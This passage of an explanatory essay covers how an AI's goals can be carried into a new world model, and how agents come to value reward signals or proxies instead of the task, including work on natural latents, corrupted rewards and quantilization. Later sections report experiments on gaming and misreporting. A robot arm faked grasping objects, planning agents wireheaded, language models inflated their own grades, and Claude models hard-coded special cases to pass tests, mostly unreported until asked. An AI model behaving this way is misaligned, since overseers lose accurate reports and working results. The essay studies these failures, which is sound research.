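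Suppose the designer wrote the goal in the first ontology, as one point for every gram of heavy, shiny, yellow material in the vault. When the robot reaches the third ontology, it could keep the rule as written and look for any atoms that produce this appearance. It would then fill the vault with pyrite, which is cheaper. It could instead work out what the designer's samples of gold had in common and switch to atoms with 79 protons, much as Kripke and Putnam's account of the word "gold" would suggest. That would exclude pyrite, but gold chloride would still earn 0.65 points per gram. Or the robot could count only metal that consists mostly of these atoms, which would also exclude gold chloride.

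All three translations count the nuggets, and they differ only over things that the first ontology couldn't tell apart or didn't consider. So the old goal can't settle which is right. The last translation is probably closest to what most people mean when they ask for gold, and for them, counting pyrite was a mistake in the original rule. But a refiner might be happy with the salt, and a jeweller might care more about the colour than the protons.

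### Carrying a goal from one model to another

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc calls it an *ontological crisis* when an agent adopts a new ontology in which its goal may no longer be well defined. Defining the goal over sensor readings would avoid the crisis, since the possible readings stay the same, but de Blanc rejects this because readings are only a proxy. Instead, programmers would write a utility function over a model they understand, and a fixed procedure would translate it to the other models the agent might adopt.

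De Blanc's procedure works for models with a finite number of hidden states:

1. For the old model and the new one, write down the probability of moving from each state to each other state after each action, and the probability of each sensor reading in each state.
2. Choose a map φ that turns each new state into a set of probabilities over the old states, and a second map ψ that goes the other way.
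3. For each action, translate a new state into the old model with φ, predict the result there, and translate it back with ψ. Measure how far this is from the new model's own prediction. Then do the same starting from the old model.
4. Measure how far apart the two models' predicted sensor readings are for matching states.
5. Add up all these differences, and adjust φ and ψ to make the total as small as possible.
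6. Score each new state by averaging the old scores, weighted by φ.

If *s* is a new state and *o* an old one, the last step is

new score of *s* = Σ φ(*o* | *s*) × old score of *o*.

De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. A program searched for φ by starting from random maps and repeatedly making small improvements. In the best of ten runs, φ matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, and split the new middle place almost evenly between the two old middle places. The right end therefore scored 1 and everywhere else 0, as hoped. If the goal had been to stand in the second place from the left, the new second place would have scored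 1 and the middle place about 0.5.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it would take too much computing for large ontologies. It also assumes the agent keeps the same sensors and actions. The program found several locally best maps even for this small corridor, so a different run could have produced a different goal.

Another limit is that the method carries over mistakes in what the designer wrote. In the gold example, gold and pyrite are separate states in the robot's new model, but both look most like "heavy yellow lump" in the old one. The method would probably map both to that state and give them the same score, so the robot would go on collecting pyrite. The method also can't score anything higher than the best state in the old model, because every new score is an average of old ones.

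A good map may not exist. Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, studies similar models with hidden states, actions and outputs. Some of them predict exactly the same outputs, yet no map connects their states even approximately. Under some further conditions, good maps do exist between the smallest possible models of certain restricted kinds, such as those whose next state is determined by the last state, the action and the output. This holds even if the models' predictions differ slightly. Cifuentes's maps send each state to a single state, while de Blanc's can spread it over several. The negative result therefore doesn't apply directly to de Blanc's method, though it does show that models with identical predictions can still be hard to match.

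### A machine that makes diamonds

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* uses diamond as its example because the amount of diamond seems easy to define, as the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The task is to write a program that, given as much computing power as it needs, would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The programmers might be wrong about what carbon atoms ultimately consist of, or they might know exactly what diamond is but be unable to find it in the machine's model.

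AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, has the second problem in an extreme form. One of the programs it uses to predict the pictures from its webcam might contain a model of every atom in the room, but the programmers wouldn't know how to read that model. They could interpret only the pictures the program predicts, and AIXI could fake those.

Suppose the programmers therefore allow only hypotheses about universes of classical atoms, as physicists might have imagined them in 1900. The model lists each carbon atom as an object of type 6, along with the atoms bonded to it, so counting diamond is easy. But our universe follows quantum physics, so none of the permitted hypotheses is true. The simplest one that fits the evidence describes an enormous computer, made of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls the webcam. The machine would then try to make diamonds in the imaginary universe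 outside this computer, and it's hard to say what it would do in ours.

A sensible machine would decide that carbon atoms had always been nuclei with six protons, and go on making diamonds. Arbital calls this *utility rebinding* and describes it as an open problem for which nobody has a candidate formula. The problem may also arise long before a machine discovers new physics, because the machine is likely to find more efficient ways to represent what it already knows. For example, a practical machine would model wings when designing an aeroplane and atoms when doing chemistry, and its utility function would have to work at both levels.

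Rebinding also involves decisions about value. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, so a diamond maximiser would have to decide whether it counts, as the gold robot would with gold-198. Arbital compares this to deciding how much we should care about chimpanzees, which have some but not all of the abilities we value in people.

The machine could ask its programmers, but first it would have to find them in its new model. If its old model defined a programmer as something made of classical carbon atoms, it would face the same problem again. One commenter on Arbital thought the problem came from writing definitions directly into a model. A machine that had learned what a programmer is from its observations could repeat the learning process under its new physics. This seems right for ordinary cases, and it's a good reason not to write such definitions by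 hand. But it helps less with carbon-14, since a concept learned before anyone knew about neutrons may fit either answer.

Turner, who sees reward mainly as a way of strengthening habits, has proposed a way to train a machine to value diamonds without specifying what purity or arrangement of atoms counts as one. The trainers would start with a large model that had already learned to imitate people and had learned about the world from several kinds of data, including plenty about diamonds. They would then have it control a robot, reward it for approaching diamonds, and penalise it for approaching sapphires, chairs or shiny white objects. If the model already has a concept of diamond, this training would probably connect that concept to the decision to approach, and the robot would then seek typical diamonds.

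Turner presents this as a plausible story with many invented details. The aim is a machine that makes lots of diamonds, not as many as possible, so borderline cases matter less. A robot that is satisfied with ordinary gold nuggets may never need to decide whether gold chloride counts as gold. A maximiser would look for the easiest thing to get that its rule accepts, so a small mistake at the edge of the rule could determine most of what it does.

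One critic replied that this training would also produce goals about glittering things, stones cut in certain styles, or being near diamonds, and that we can't predict which goals would survive once the machine began to reflect on them. Turner agreed that the wrong goals might form, but argued that a machine whose choices were mainly about diamonds would reject any change to itself that it expected to lead to fewer diamonds.

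That argument works if the machine can tell that a change would lead to fewer diamonds. During an ontological crisis, it may have several candidate definitions of a diamond, and each could look best when the machine uses that definition to count diamonds. Turner lists sudden changes of ontology among the open questions. A machine might believe that it is a robot and want to be near diamonds, then learn that it is a program running across a server farm. It's unclear what "near" should mean then.

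### Goals in somebody else's model

A robot that works for an owner has to translate the owner's goal as well as its own, and it can't read the owner's model. In *The Pointers Problem*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth argues that people's goals are about latent variables in their own models, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. But some things people care about may not exist. Wentworth's example is a person who wants ghosts to be happy. A machine can't make ghosts happy if there are none, and only making the person believe the ghosts are happy wouldn't be what the person wanted.

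The pointers problem is to find what in the world, or in another model, corresponds to the variables in a person's model, and to say what "corresponds" means. A machine that plans with the person's model will make bad predictions wherever that model is wrong, but the machine's own model may lack the variables the person cares about. For example, a robot that models the world in terms of protons would lack its owner's variable for gold if the owner knows gold only as a heavy yellow metal.

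The robot can't solve this just by watching what its owner chooses. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures from different possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. The person ranks worlds low when the pictures include news reports of mass graves, but doesn't notice genocides that the pictures leave out. The AI might conclude that the person prefers genocides to stay out of the news. Choices also give little evidence of how much someone cares about the happiness of strangers they can't affect.

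In the discussion of Alexander's blue-minimizing robot, one commenter imagined a robot that behaves the same way but plans its actions. It models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, predicts that any blue cell it shoots will change colour, and prefers futures with fewer blue cells. The commenter asked what this robot "actually wants", given that the world is not a grid of coloured cells.

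We could follow De Blanc's method and look for whatever behaves most like a blue cell. A blue uniform is a fairly good match, since it looks blue and a laser would scorch it. A hologram is a worse match, because it stays blue when the robot shoots it. But blue dye and blue light entering the camera may match about equally well wherever the robot normally works. The robot's goal gives no reason to choose between them, so there may be no fact about which it wants.

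Another commenter replied that the robot has no interest in the question, but people do because they can think about their goals. If people were asked what they would want under a strange new ontology, they might say that they had a few guesses but would rather defer to a smarter version of themselves. This gives them a way to look for an answer, though two smarter versions of the same person might still disagree.

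### Variables that two models must share

Translation would be easier if any good model of the world had to contain certain variables. In Everitt and others' work on scoring a model, the designer chooses the variables, and even a method that recovers a machine's causal model from its behaviour has to express the result in some set of variables. *Math for AI safety* asks whose variables these would be. It describes *natural latents* as a first answer and mentions another approach, *condensation*, which studies how an agent's concepts form from its predictions.

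Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable things but may explain them differently. In the example from *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice thinks that a series of numbers comes from rolls of a biased die, while Bob models the same numbers with a complicated neural network. Alice's latent variable is natural if it meets two conditions:

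- *Mediation*: once you know the variable's value, neither observable tells you anything more about the other.
- *Redundancy*: you can work out the variable's value from either observable alone.

Bob's latent variables have to meet only the first condition. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's variable is then a function of Bob's, so anyone who knew the values of Bob's variables could in principle calculate hers. This is because Bob's variables must capture all the information that the two observables share. That information includes the value of Alice's variable, which either observable alone is enough to determine.

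They also prove that no weaker conditions would give Alice this guarantee. Bob could use either observable as his latent variable, so Alice's variable is guaranteed to be a function of his only if each observable determines it on its own.

The temperature of a gas is roughly a natural latent. Measuring any moderately large chunk of the gas reveals the temperature, and once we know the temperature, the details of one chunk tell us almost nothing about a distant one. Gold may work similarly. If someone saws a bar in half, tests on either half will show what it is made of, and after that a scratch on one half tells us nothing about the other. If a robot's model predicts both halves as well as ours does and fully explains why they are alike, it must contain the information that the bar is gold, whatever its variables look like.

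The conditions only have to hold approximately. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. The side that came up more often in the first batch can nearly always be inferred from the second, with an average remaining uncertainty of 0.058 bits, where 1 bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. The theorem then guarantees that someone who models only the coin's bias can infer the first batch's majority with no more than about 0.12 bits of uncertainty remaining.

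There is also some evidence that different minds arrive at similar concepts. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies must already have picked out most of the things a word might refer to, because they learn new words from a handful of examples. Separately trained neural networks often develop similar internal structure too, although Cifuentes notes that the extent of this is unclear.

The theorem shows that some calculation would find gold in the robot's model, but someone still has to discover which one. It assumes that both agents make the same predictions. In the online discussion of *Natural Latents*, the authors acknowledged that their results don't always hold when predictions agree only approximately, though another version of the theory partly avoids this problem.

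An owner who can't tell gold from pyrite will disagree with a better-informed robot about what acid will do to a yellow lump. They may still agree about its colour and weight, and the theorem could apply to those observations. If it does, it guarantees that the robot can find the owner's old idea of a heavy yellow lump in its own model, but the robot must still decide how to revise that idea.

Parts of the theory were also unfinished when Wentworth and Lorell published it. They had announced a proof that whenever a looser, probabilistic kind of natural latent exists, one of the stricter kind does too, but then found a fatal flaw in the proof. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* reports evidence for the claim but does not prove it.

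*A Test Suite for Concepts* criticizes work on natural latents for repeatedly using examples such as gases, dogs, trees and biased coins, and very rarely considering friendship or goodness. One commenter there doubted that even "chair" would qualify, since chairs are alike in that one person can sit on them. Gold is probably among the easier cases because its samples share a physical structure, but a robot told to collect valuables would have a harder time.

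*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes another approach, a system that must express the latent variables it reasons with as statements in ordinary language. The designer could then ask for the probability that a lump is gold, and separately for the probability that a person would call it gold. These questions have different answers when pyrite fools the person. The method reaches only the knowledge that the system can put into words, and the designer would still have to specify whether "gold" includes the salt.

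## How far more sensors and better tests help

A machine with a usable concept of gold still has to find out whether the lump in front of it is gold. In Tyler's thread, Welch wrote that a machine responds to the outside world only while its hardware keeps its internal state "correctly synchronized with some external state". Welch's gold detector does this badly because it relies on one fixed test, so an engineer would add more tests.

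Suppose a robot examines 10,000 samples, and 1 in 100 is gold. Its colour test passes 99% of the gold and 10% of everything else. So 99 gold samples pass along with 990 others, and a sample that passes has only about a 9% chance of being gold. The robot then measures the density of the samples that passed, using a test that passes 99% of gold and 1% of other samples. If the two tests make their mistakes independently, about 98 gold samples and 10 others pass both, and the chance that one of these is gold rises to about 91%. Another independent test as good as the density test would raise it to 99.9%.

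These gains depend on the tests failing independently. Tungsten has almost the same density as gold, and a thin coat of gold makes it yellow. Suppose the 99 worthless samples that pass the density test are all gilded tungsten. Each test has the same error rates as before, but all 99 fakes pass both tests, along with the 98 pieces of gold. The robot can be only about 50% confident that a sample passing both tests is gold, which is about what the density test alone would give.

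Adding tests can fail to help if the tests share a part. If one faulty program interprets both the camera and the scale, and it reports the density of gold for anything yellow, the density test will pass everything the colour test passed. The robot's confidence will stay at 9% however many such tests it runs. Similar problems affect reward models, programs trained to score a language model's answers. According to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), earlier research found that combining several reward models reduces the number of bad answers that get high scores but does not eliminate them.

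### Searching for whatever passes

The 91% figure also holds only if nobody chose the samples because they pass. If a workshop that knows about both tests adds 1,000 pieces of gilded tungsten to the pile, about 1,108 samples will pass, and only 98 of them will be gold. The robot's confidence should fall back to 9%, although neither test has changed.

Even without a counterfeiter, a robot can cause the same problem by searching for whatever scores highest. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of a program with three possible outputs.

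| Output | How often the program produces it | Real quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The score is a good guide to the quality of the outputs the program usually produces, but the worst output, C, has the highest score. If the program draws four outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, the average quality rises from 0.74 to 0.84, because it usually finds an A. If it draws 100, it will probably find a C, and the average quality falls to 0.47.

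*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this rise and fall as one of four possible patterns. Quality can also improve steadily, decline from the start, or decline and then recover. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that comparing more candidates in models that control robots increasingly favours those whose predicted scores are too high.

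Extra tests help more when a robot uses them to check its work than when it is trying to pass them. If its goal is for both tests to pass, the robot has no reason to care about the tungsten, and a third test would only add another requirement. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a related result in a formal model. Unless the designer specifies the proxy in astronomically fine detail, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises it will do worse than one that knows nothing about the goal. A much simpler proxy can still be useful if the agent's capabilities are limited enough.

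### When the reward itself may be wrong

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) examines what a learner can do if it knows that its rewards may be false. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the maximum reward.

In their model, every state *s* of the world has a true reward between 0 and 1. A corruption function *C* turns this into the reward that the learner observes:

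observed reward in *s* = *C*(*s*, true reward in *s*).

*C* leaves the reward unchanged in an ordinary state but turns every reward into 1 in the shower. Everitt and colleagues measure failure by *regret*, which is how much less true reward a learner gets than one that knew the environment from the start.

They prove that no learner can do well without further assumptions. For any world, there is a mirror world in which each true reward *r* becomes 1 − *r*, and a different corruption function keeps the observed rewards the same. The learner can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves the same way in both. If it earns 80 points of true reward in 100 steps in one world, it earns 20 in the other. So any learner's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible learner. The robot may distrust the shower and bake cakes instead, but it has no better reason to trust its reward for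 baking.

Everitt and colleagues then make the problem much easier. They limit the number of corrupt states, let the learner go to any state and stay there, and make high true rewards common. A learner that maximises observed reward can still do almost as badly as possible, and so can one that tries to maximise true reward and uses observed reward only as evidence of it. Once the second learner has visited every state, it stays in the one that seems best. If that state is corrupt, nothing it observes there will correct the mistake. With 100 states that might be corrupt, its regret can reach 0.99 per step, out of a possible 1.

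This learner has the kind of goal that Welch thought impossible, but it may still spend its life in the shower. It would leave if it knew the truth, whereas the learner that wants observed reward would stay even if it knew.

The learner is trapped because it can observe a state's reward only while it is in that state. If the robot could also ask someone in the kitchen whether showering is good for it, it would have a report from outside the shower. Everitt and colleagues prove that a learner can find all the true rewards if it can check each state either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2*q* states, where *q* is the largest number of states that could be corrupt. If at most two states are corrupt, five are enough, because three correct reports will outvote two false ones.

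Dretske's proposal about learning several routes to the same thing is similar, but this theorem gives the number needed. The theorem also implies that some ways of teaching a machine are better than others. Stories can describe almost any situation, and a supervisor can evaluate the robot's behaviour after it returns to the lab. Watching a person is less reliable, because people's actions mostly reveal the value of states they can easily reach. Everitt and colleagues point out that people learn their values in all these ways, as well as from pleasure and pain.

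The vote works only if the corruption depends on where the learner is when it receives a report. Gilded tungsten looks like gold from all five places, so the vote would be unanimous and wrong. The theorem also assumes that the learner always knows its state and can't affect the corruption, so it doesn't cover an agent that could build itself a delusion box.

### Choosing at random from the better options

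For learners with no second source of information, Everitt and colleagues consider *quantilization*, an idea from Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A quantilizer picks at random from the better options, for example the top 10%, instead of taking the highest-scoring one. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the need for this with a machine that is told to make money on the stock market and might cause a crash because its goal doesn't mention crashes. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to taking an apple at random from a big heap that contains one rotten apple. The pick is very likely safe, while someone who searched the heap for the best apple by a faulty standard might pick the rotten one.

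In the simplest version, the learner visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward above some threshold, and stays there. Suppose there are 1,000 states and one is corrupt. Everitt and colleagues assume that high rewards are common enough that at least 3.2% of states, or 32, have rewards of 0.968 or more. With a threshold of 0.968, the learner has at most about a 1 in 32 chance of picking the corrupt state. Its average true reward is therefore at least 0.968 × 0.968, or about 0.94, and its regret is at most about 0.06. If 1% of the states were corrupt, the best threshold would be 0.9 and the regret could be as high as 0.19.

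They also tested the idea in a small grid world. One tile showed a reward of 1 but was really worth 0, and one, two or four goal tiles were really worth 0.9. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps each. Q-learning is a standard reinforcement learning method.

| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Quantilizer with a threshold of 0.2 | Quantilizer with a threshold of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
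| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

Q-learning got stuck on the corrupt tile. The quantilizers usually did much better, but their results varied widely between runs because a quantilizer that picks the corrupt tile stays there too. With only one goal tile, the stricter threshold was hardly better than Q-learning.

Whether randomness helps depends on what is chosen at random. Suppose 99 actions lead to a corrupt state and one leads to an honest state that is almost as rewarding. A learner that sometimes acts at random will nearly always end up in the corrupt state. A quantilizer that chooses between the two states rather than among the hundred actions has an even chance of picking the honest one. In the tests on robot models, spreading the choice over several high-scoring candidates helped only modestly.

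A quantilizer gives up some reward even when nothing is corrupt, because it passes over the best option by design. Visiting every state is also impractical outside a toy world, and Everitt and colleagues say their more general version is unsuitable for practical use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report on the safety of artificial general intelligence, predicts that limiting optimisation in this way would restrict an agent's planning too much to be worthwhile.

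Quantilization also needs a set of options in which bad ones are rare, and *Embedded Agency* asks where such a set would come from. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a case where the score greatly overrates an output that is already common. A method that limited selection still got a score of 0.87 and a true reward of only 0.04. Similarly, if most of the yellow lumps in a valley are pyrite, someone who picks at random from the yellowest will mostly get pyrite.

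### Testing the sensor

A robot can also test its sensor by changing something in the world and checking whether the reading changes as it should. A reading of 5 lux could mean that the dark-seeking robot is in the cellar, or that it is in the 500-lux room with its photocell covered by tape that lets through 1% of the light. If the robot turns on a lamp that adds 300 lux at the photocell, measured outside any tape, the reading will rise to 305 in the cellar but only to 8 in the bright room.

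If the robot has no lamp, it could move the photocell around. A reading that stays the same in front of a window and under a table probably comes from a broken wire. These tests work because the robot can predict how the reading will change if the photocell is working, and a simple fault is unlikely to produce the same change.

Unlike a robot that seeks only low readings, a robot that seeks darkness has a reason to light the lamp, as long as the result might change where it goes and the light doesn't interrupt the darkness for too long.

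More elaborate tampering could survive these tests, because an experiment needs something to carry it out and something to record the result, and either could be compromised. *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), adds that if people ask an AI to design an experiment that would reveal tampering, the experiment might itself tamper with the sensors. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", or getting a machine to report what it knows. ARC argues that such failures are possible but doesn't estimate how likely they are.

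### People as sensors

Asking a person adds another sensor. A chemist may spot gilded tungsten that the robot would accept, because the chemist knows about other tests and about counterfeiters. But if five people judge the robot's work from the same video, they share what Everitt and colleagues would count as one place to observe from, and someone who doctors the video can fool them all.

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* gives the example of a diamond in a vault. A machine predicts what the vault's cameras will show, but the owner wants to know whether the diamond will really stay there or only appear to. To find out, the owner could train a program on answers from people who have watched the videos. The program might learn to report what will happen to the diamond, or it might learn to report what a person watching the cameras would conclude.

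ARC's *ELK prize results* compares these two programs. When the cameras show what is happening, both answer correctly. When the diamond is gone but the cameras still show it, the program that imitates a person answers that the diamond is still there. If the people who supplied the training answers were fooled in the same way, that program will fit the training data better than the other one.

The owner could give the people extra cameras that the machine was never trained to predict. This would catch some tampering, but a capable machine might work out where the cameras are and predict what they will show too. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) provides datasets of falsified measurements for studying how to detect such tampering. People's judgements help because people often know things the machine's other sensors miss, but a machine that aims at their approval can try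 to fool them as it would any other sensor.

### Perfect deception

If a deception is so good that every test, including those nobody has thought of yet, gives the result real gold would give, then more tests can't change the odds between real gold and the deception. In the same way, the robot couldn't learn from more nuggets whether the gold or the closed circuit brought its reward.

The robot could be after gold without ever being certain that it had any. If it prefers simpler explanations, it has a reason to consider the deception very unlikely, because someone would have to build the deception, maintain it and anticipate every test. This preference is an assumption, but the mirror worlds show that any learner needs assumptions of some kind. People rely on a similar one when they trust that their gold rings are gold.

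The robot can also compare plans without ruling out the deception. Suppose it can mine 10 nuggets, or build a device that will show it 1,000 nuggets and pass its every test. It thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that it is already perfectly deceived and no plan would bring it real gold. Mining is then worth 9.99999 nuggets, and the device is worth none. If the chance were one in two, mining would still be worth 5 nuggets and the device nothing. The doubt reduces the value of every plan by the same proportion, so it doesn't change which plan is best. As with other plans to tamper, the robot chooses beforehand, while its world model still distinguishes a mine from a device that imitates one.

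In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (2018), Everitt and Hutter define what a designer wants much as Hibbard's model-based utility functions do, by averaging the scores of the states that could lie behind an agent's observations, weighted by how probable each state is. A real agent would have to estimate these probabilities and could get them wrong, but it wouldn't need any of them to be 0 or 1.

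So a robot can have a goal about the world without being certain about the world. Tyler's prior probability of 1 applied to the machine's belief about its purpose. The same certainty about a lump of metal would do harm, because the robot would have no reason to test the lump. Without that certainty, the robot can keep testing and refuse to build the device, but someone else might still deceive it. If a dealer sells it tungsten that passes every test it can perform, it will fill its vault with tungsten and never find out that it has failed at its goal.

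## What trained systems and robots have done

The robot that buys gilded tungsten is seeking gold and mistakes the tungsten for it, while the robot that tapes over its photocell is seeking a low reading and may have no false beliefs. To tell which kind of machine we have, we need to know what it believed and what it does once it learns the truth. Experiments on trained systems sometimes provide that evidence, but often they show only that a machine did what its training had rewarded, which doesn't show that it had either goal.

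### An arm in front of a camera

In 2017 OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots with rewards learned from people's choices between pairs of short clips. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), one robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such choices. Making them took the person less than an hour, while the robot got about 70 hours of simulated practice.

Another robot was meant to grasp objects, but it learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the object so that it only seemed to be grasping it. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

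The evaluators approved clips that showed the gripper in front of the object, so training strengthened the movements that put it there. OpenAI describes such behaviour as tricking the evaluators. They did form a false belief, but nothing in the experiment shows that the robot had any beliefs about them. The robot may never have distinguished grasping the object from appearing to grasp it. If so, it had neither a goal about the signal nor a mistaken belief about the world.

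Agents that plan can distinguish a goal from the signal that stands for it. Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, ran approximate versions of AIXI in grids between 7 and 20 squares wide. The agent normally searched for a dispenser that paid out rewards. If it stepped on a blue square, every later reward became the largest whole number the program could safely handle, roughly 10 quadrillion. In other versions, the blue square changed the rule that assigned rewards, or made every square look like a dispenser. Agents that planned far enough ahead consistently stepped on the blue square, while those with limited planning sometimes did not.

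These agents have a goal about the signal because the researchers built them to choose by predicted reward. The experiment therefore supports the theoretical prediction about what reward maximisers do, but it can't show whether ordinary training produces them.

Majha and colleagues also question rewarding an agent for its beliefs. A cleaning robot rewarded for believing that the room is tidy could edit the memory that stores the belief. They didn't test this case. As with rewriting a scoring program, this seems to be a danger only for an agent that scores its own predicted beliefs instead of the predicted state of the room.

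### Language models that grade their own work

Developers increasingly have language models evaluate their own answers during training. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) tested what happens when a model's grade for its own work becomes its reward. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: deciding whether a film review was positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples.

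| Condition | Does the model grade its answer? | What determines the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An external score |
| Honest | Yes | An external score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

The Honest and Selfgrade conditions used the same prompts, so the only difference between them was whether the grade controlled the reward.

When Llama summarised articles in the Selfgrade condition, its reward rose to about 0.95 out of 1, but its external score was about 0.05. In the Control condition, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting measured *grade inflation* by subtracting the average external score from the average grade. For summaries, grade inflation was about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition and 0.55 in the Honest condition, so roughly 0.37 of it appeared only when the grade controlled the reward.

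The 0.55 is harder to interpret because the external score for summaries was ROUGE, which measures how many words or phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. A good summary in different words can score badly, so some of the apparent overconfidence may come from ROUGE being too strict. In the Honest condition, inflation was near zero or negative for arithmetic and film reviews, where the right answers are clear.

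In the Selfgrade condition, inflation for film reviews was only about 0.20. Africa and Ting suggest that ambiguous tasks make a guaranteed high grade more attractive. Higher accuracy also leaves less room for inflation. Mistral still got 75% of its arithmetic right in this condition, so its inflation for arithmetic could not exceed 0.25.

They also prove when manipulating a measurement pays. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ, which is less than 1. The machine can always take an action that makes its observed reward 1, while working on the task earns at most *r* per step on average, with *r* below 1. Manipulating the measurement forever is worth

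1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ).

Working for one step and then doing whatever earns the most is worth at most

*r* + γ / (1 − γ).

Manipulation is worth at least 1 − *r* more than a step of work followed by the best alternative. For example, if *r* is 0.2 and γ is 0.9, manipulation is worth 10 and the other option is worth at most 9.2. The Selfgrade condition meets these requirements because the model can always give itself full marks. But the proof is about the best policy for collecting observed reward, which a learner might not find.

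The models' behaviour fits a goal about the signal, but it also fits Turner's view that reward trains habits. High grades brought reward, so training made them more likely, whether or not the model had any idea of reward. Llama's poor summaries also don't show that it gave up good summaries to get reward, because reward in the Selfgrade condition never depended on the summary.

One could test this by telling a trained model that low grades will now earn the reward. A model that wanted reward and believed the message would start giving low grades at once, while a model with a habit of giving high grades would continue until further training changed it. Africa and Ting didn't run such a test, so their results don't establish a goal of either kind.

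They warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades even when the grades don't affect its reward, for instance to influence whether its developers deploy it. That model would be manipulating a signal to achieve something in the world.

### Passing tests without doing the task

Developers often train language models to program by rewarding them when their code passes a set of tests. The tests work like a sensor for correct software, but a program can pass them without being correct.

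In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave three of Anthropic's Claude models programming tasks whose tests no correct program could pass. In half of the tasks, one test required a wrong answer. For example, an adding program might have to return 5 for 2 + 2, which it could do only by treating that input as a special case. In the other half, the tests contradicted each other, and no model passed any of them.

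| Model | Passed with one wrong test | Passed out of all impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 39 of 90 | 39 of 180 (21.7%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 of 90 | 5 of 180 (2.8%) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 of 60 | 2 of 120 (1.7%) |

Ghosh collected 55 passes of this kind across all conditions, including some not in the table. When asked for a final report, the models disclosed the special case every time. In their 52 passes, Sonnet and Opus never mentioned it before being asked.

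These models could report that the software passed only because of a special case, so in those runs they made the signal come out right while knowing that the program was wrong. This is the clearest sign of a goal about the signal in any of these experiments on language models. But the goal was easy to change. When Ghosh added an instruction not to write special cases for tests, Sonnet's passes on the same 60 tasks fell from 22 to 1. The instruction may have corrected an assumption that the user wanted the tests to pass by any means.

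Haiku provides some evidence of a model declining to cheat. It passed 57 of 60 tasks in their original form, so it could program well enough, and a special case takes little skill to write. But it passed only 2 of the 60 tasks when they included a wrong test, and Opus passed only 5 of 90 such tasks. This resembles a gold collector that could easily raise its counter but leaves it alone. We can't be sure that the models rejected the special case, though, since they may not have thought of it.

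Task difficulty can also affect how often models take shortcuts. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks with opportunities to take shortcuts, such as skipping a check. Some models that almost never took shortcuts on the standard tasks took them more often on harder versions. In 72% of the cases where a model took a shortcut, its written reasoning explicitly justified doing so. Thaman suggests that models often present such shortcuts as legitimate problem-solving. If the models do treat them as legitimate, they are wrong about what the task permits, not about the state of the world. But the written justifications may not have caused the behaviour, so this evidence doesn't show which kind of goal the models had.

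In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested models on unseen problems in an environment that contained no answers. Nearly every model tried to find the answer instead of working it out, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui thinks they learned this shortcut in training environments where answers were available.

Looking for an existing answer doesn't by itself show that a model's goal is the signal. A model that copies a genuine repair still leaves the user with working software, just as a robot that takes gold from a neighbour's vault has real gold, even if its owner wanted it to dig. Some models also looked for hidden tests, which could help them pass without repairing anything. They kept looking even where there was nothing to find, which fits a habit at least as well as a deliberate plan.

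*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) compares a program's test results with how well the program works in more realistic use. It gave coding agents 30 tasks, ranging from a program that reads a simple data format to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not a second set of tests that used those features together. For a database, one visible test might check sorting and another grouping, while a hidden test required both.

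Every model passed nearly all the visible tests. The gap between the pass rates on visible and hidden tests was much larger on big projects. The largest gap was 21 percentage points on tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines, but 100 points on those with more than 25,000. Stronger models had smaller gaps on average, though none eliminated them. Letting the agents keep revising their work didn't reliably help.

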